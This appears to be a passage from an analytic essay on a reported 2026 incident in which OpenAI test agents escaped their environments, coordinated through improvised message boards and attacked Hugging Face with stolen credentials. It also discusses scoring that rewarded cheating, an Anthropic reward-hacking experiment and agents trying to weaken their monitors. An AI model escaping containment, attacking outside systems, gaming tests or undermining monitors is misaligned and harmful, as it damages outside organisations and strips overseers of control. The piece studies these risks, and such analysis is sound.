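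The UK AI Security Institute has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing. METR links to that report when noting that other companies' agents have set up improvised message boards too. These boards don't harm outsiders by themselves, but they suggest that the behaviour was not limited to one OpenAI model.

### Bad tests or bad agents?

OpenAI could have prevented the July attack without making its models kinder. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed, and an OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board in late May. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring models' reasoning but didn't run it on these tests. The company says the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In the same kind of test, models were also over 100 times less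 likely to attack infrastructure when they had the instructions and software that come with ChatGPT.

The scoring also encouraged cheating, according to an analysis by Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors, cited in Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*. An agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so trying to cheat couldn't lower its score.

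The agents also still depended on people. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out that they earned no money and bought no computing power, and that somebody else paid for every machine they used. No AI had redesigned itself, and there was no hard takeoff. After noticing the agents, people could lock them out, shut them down and repair the damage.

*Schneier on Security* compares the incident with the Morris worm, a program that a student released in 1988 and that overloaded thousands of computers because of a design mistake. Both were experiments that escaped, but the worm could only follow the steps its author had written, while nobody at OpenAI had thought of attacking Hugging Face. Blocking one route is therefore less effective against a system that can look for another.

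Chan and colleagues therefore treat the July attack as an early example of the loss of control they fear. They warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their developers' computers, where the developers could no longer switch them off. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one we get.

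Better tests would have prevented this attack, but they wouldn't remove the tendency behind it. Cutting the number of attackers by 99% would still have left seven of the 700, though those seven might never have found one another. Financiarul also describes an experiment in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting loopholes. The model became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers. Companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once, and other AI models help set them up and monitor them. The companies can fix the faults they find, but they are unlikely to find every exercise that rewards cheating.

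I think the harm happened when it did because faulty tests gave the agents an opportunity, which they took because they disregarded outsiders. That disregard supports the second premise of the ant analogy, that an AI might give other people's interests too little weight. It adds little support for the premises that an AI would have overwhelming power and a project that needs the resources people live on, since these agents' power came from stolen credentials and they were trying to pass a test.

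Financiarul reports that by mid-October *Fortune* had placed the attack among more than 100 cases in which agents had left their test environments and attacked the systems of outside organisations, including websites of US government agencies. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and suspended training of its most advanced systems. t3n's *Sicherheitsvorfall bei OpenAI* (2026) reports two further incidents in which the company's agents tried to weaken the systems that monitored them. In July people could stop the agents as soon as they noticed them, but that ability is little help if agents learn to avoid being noticed.
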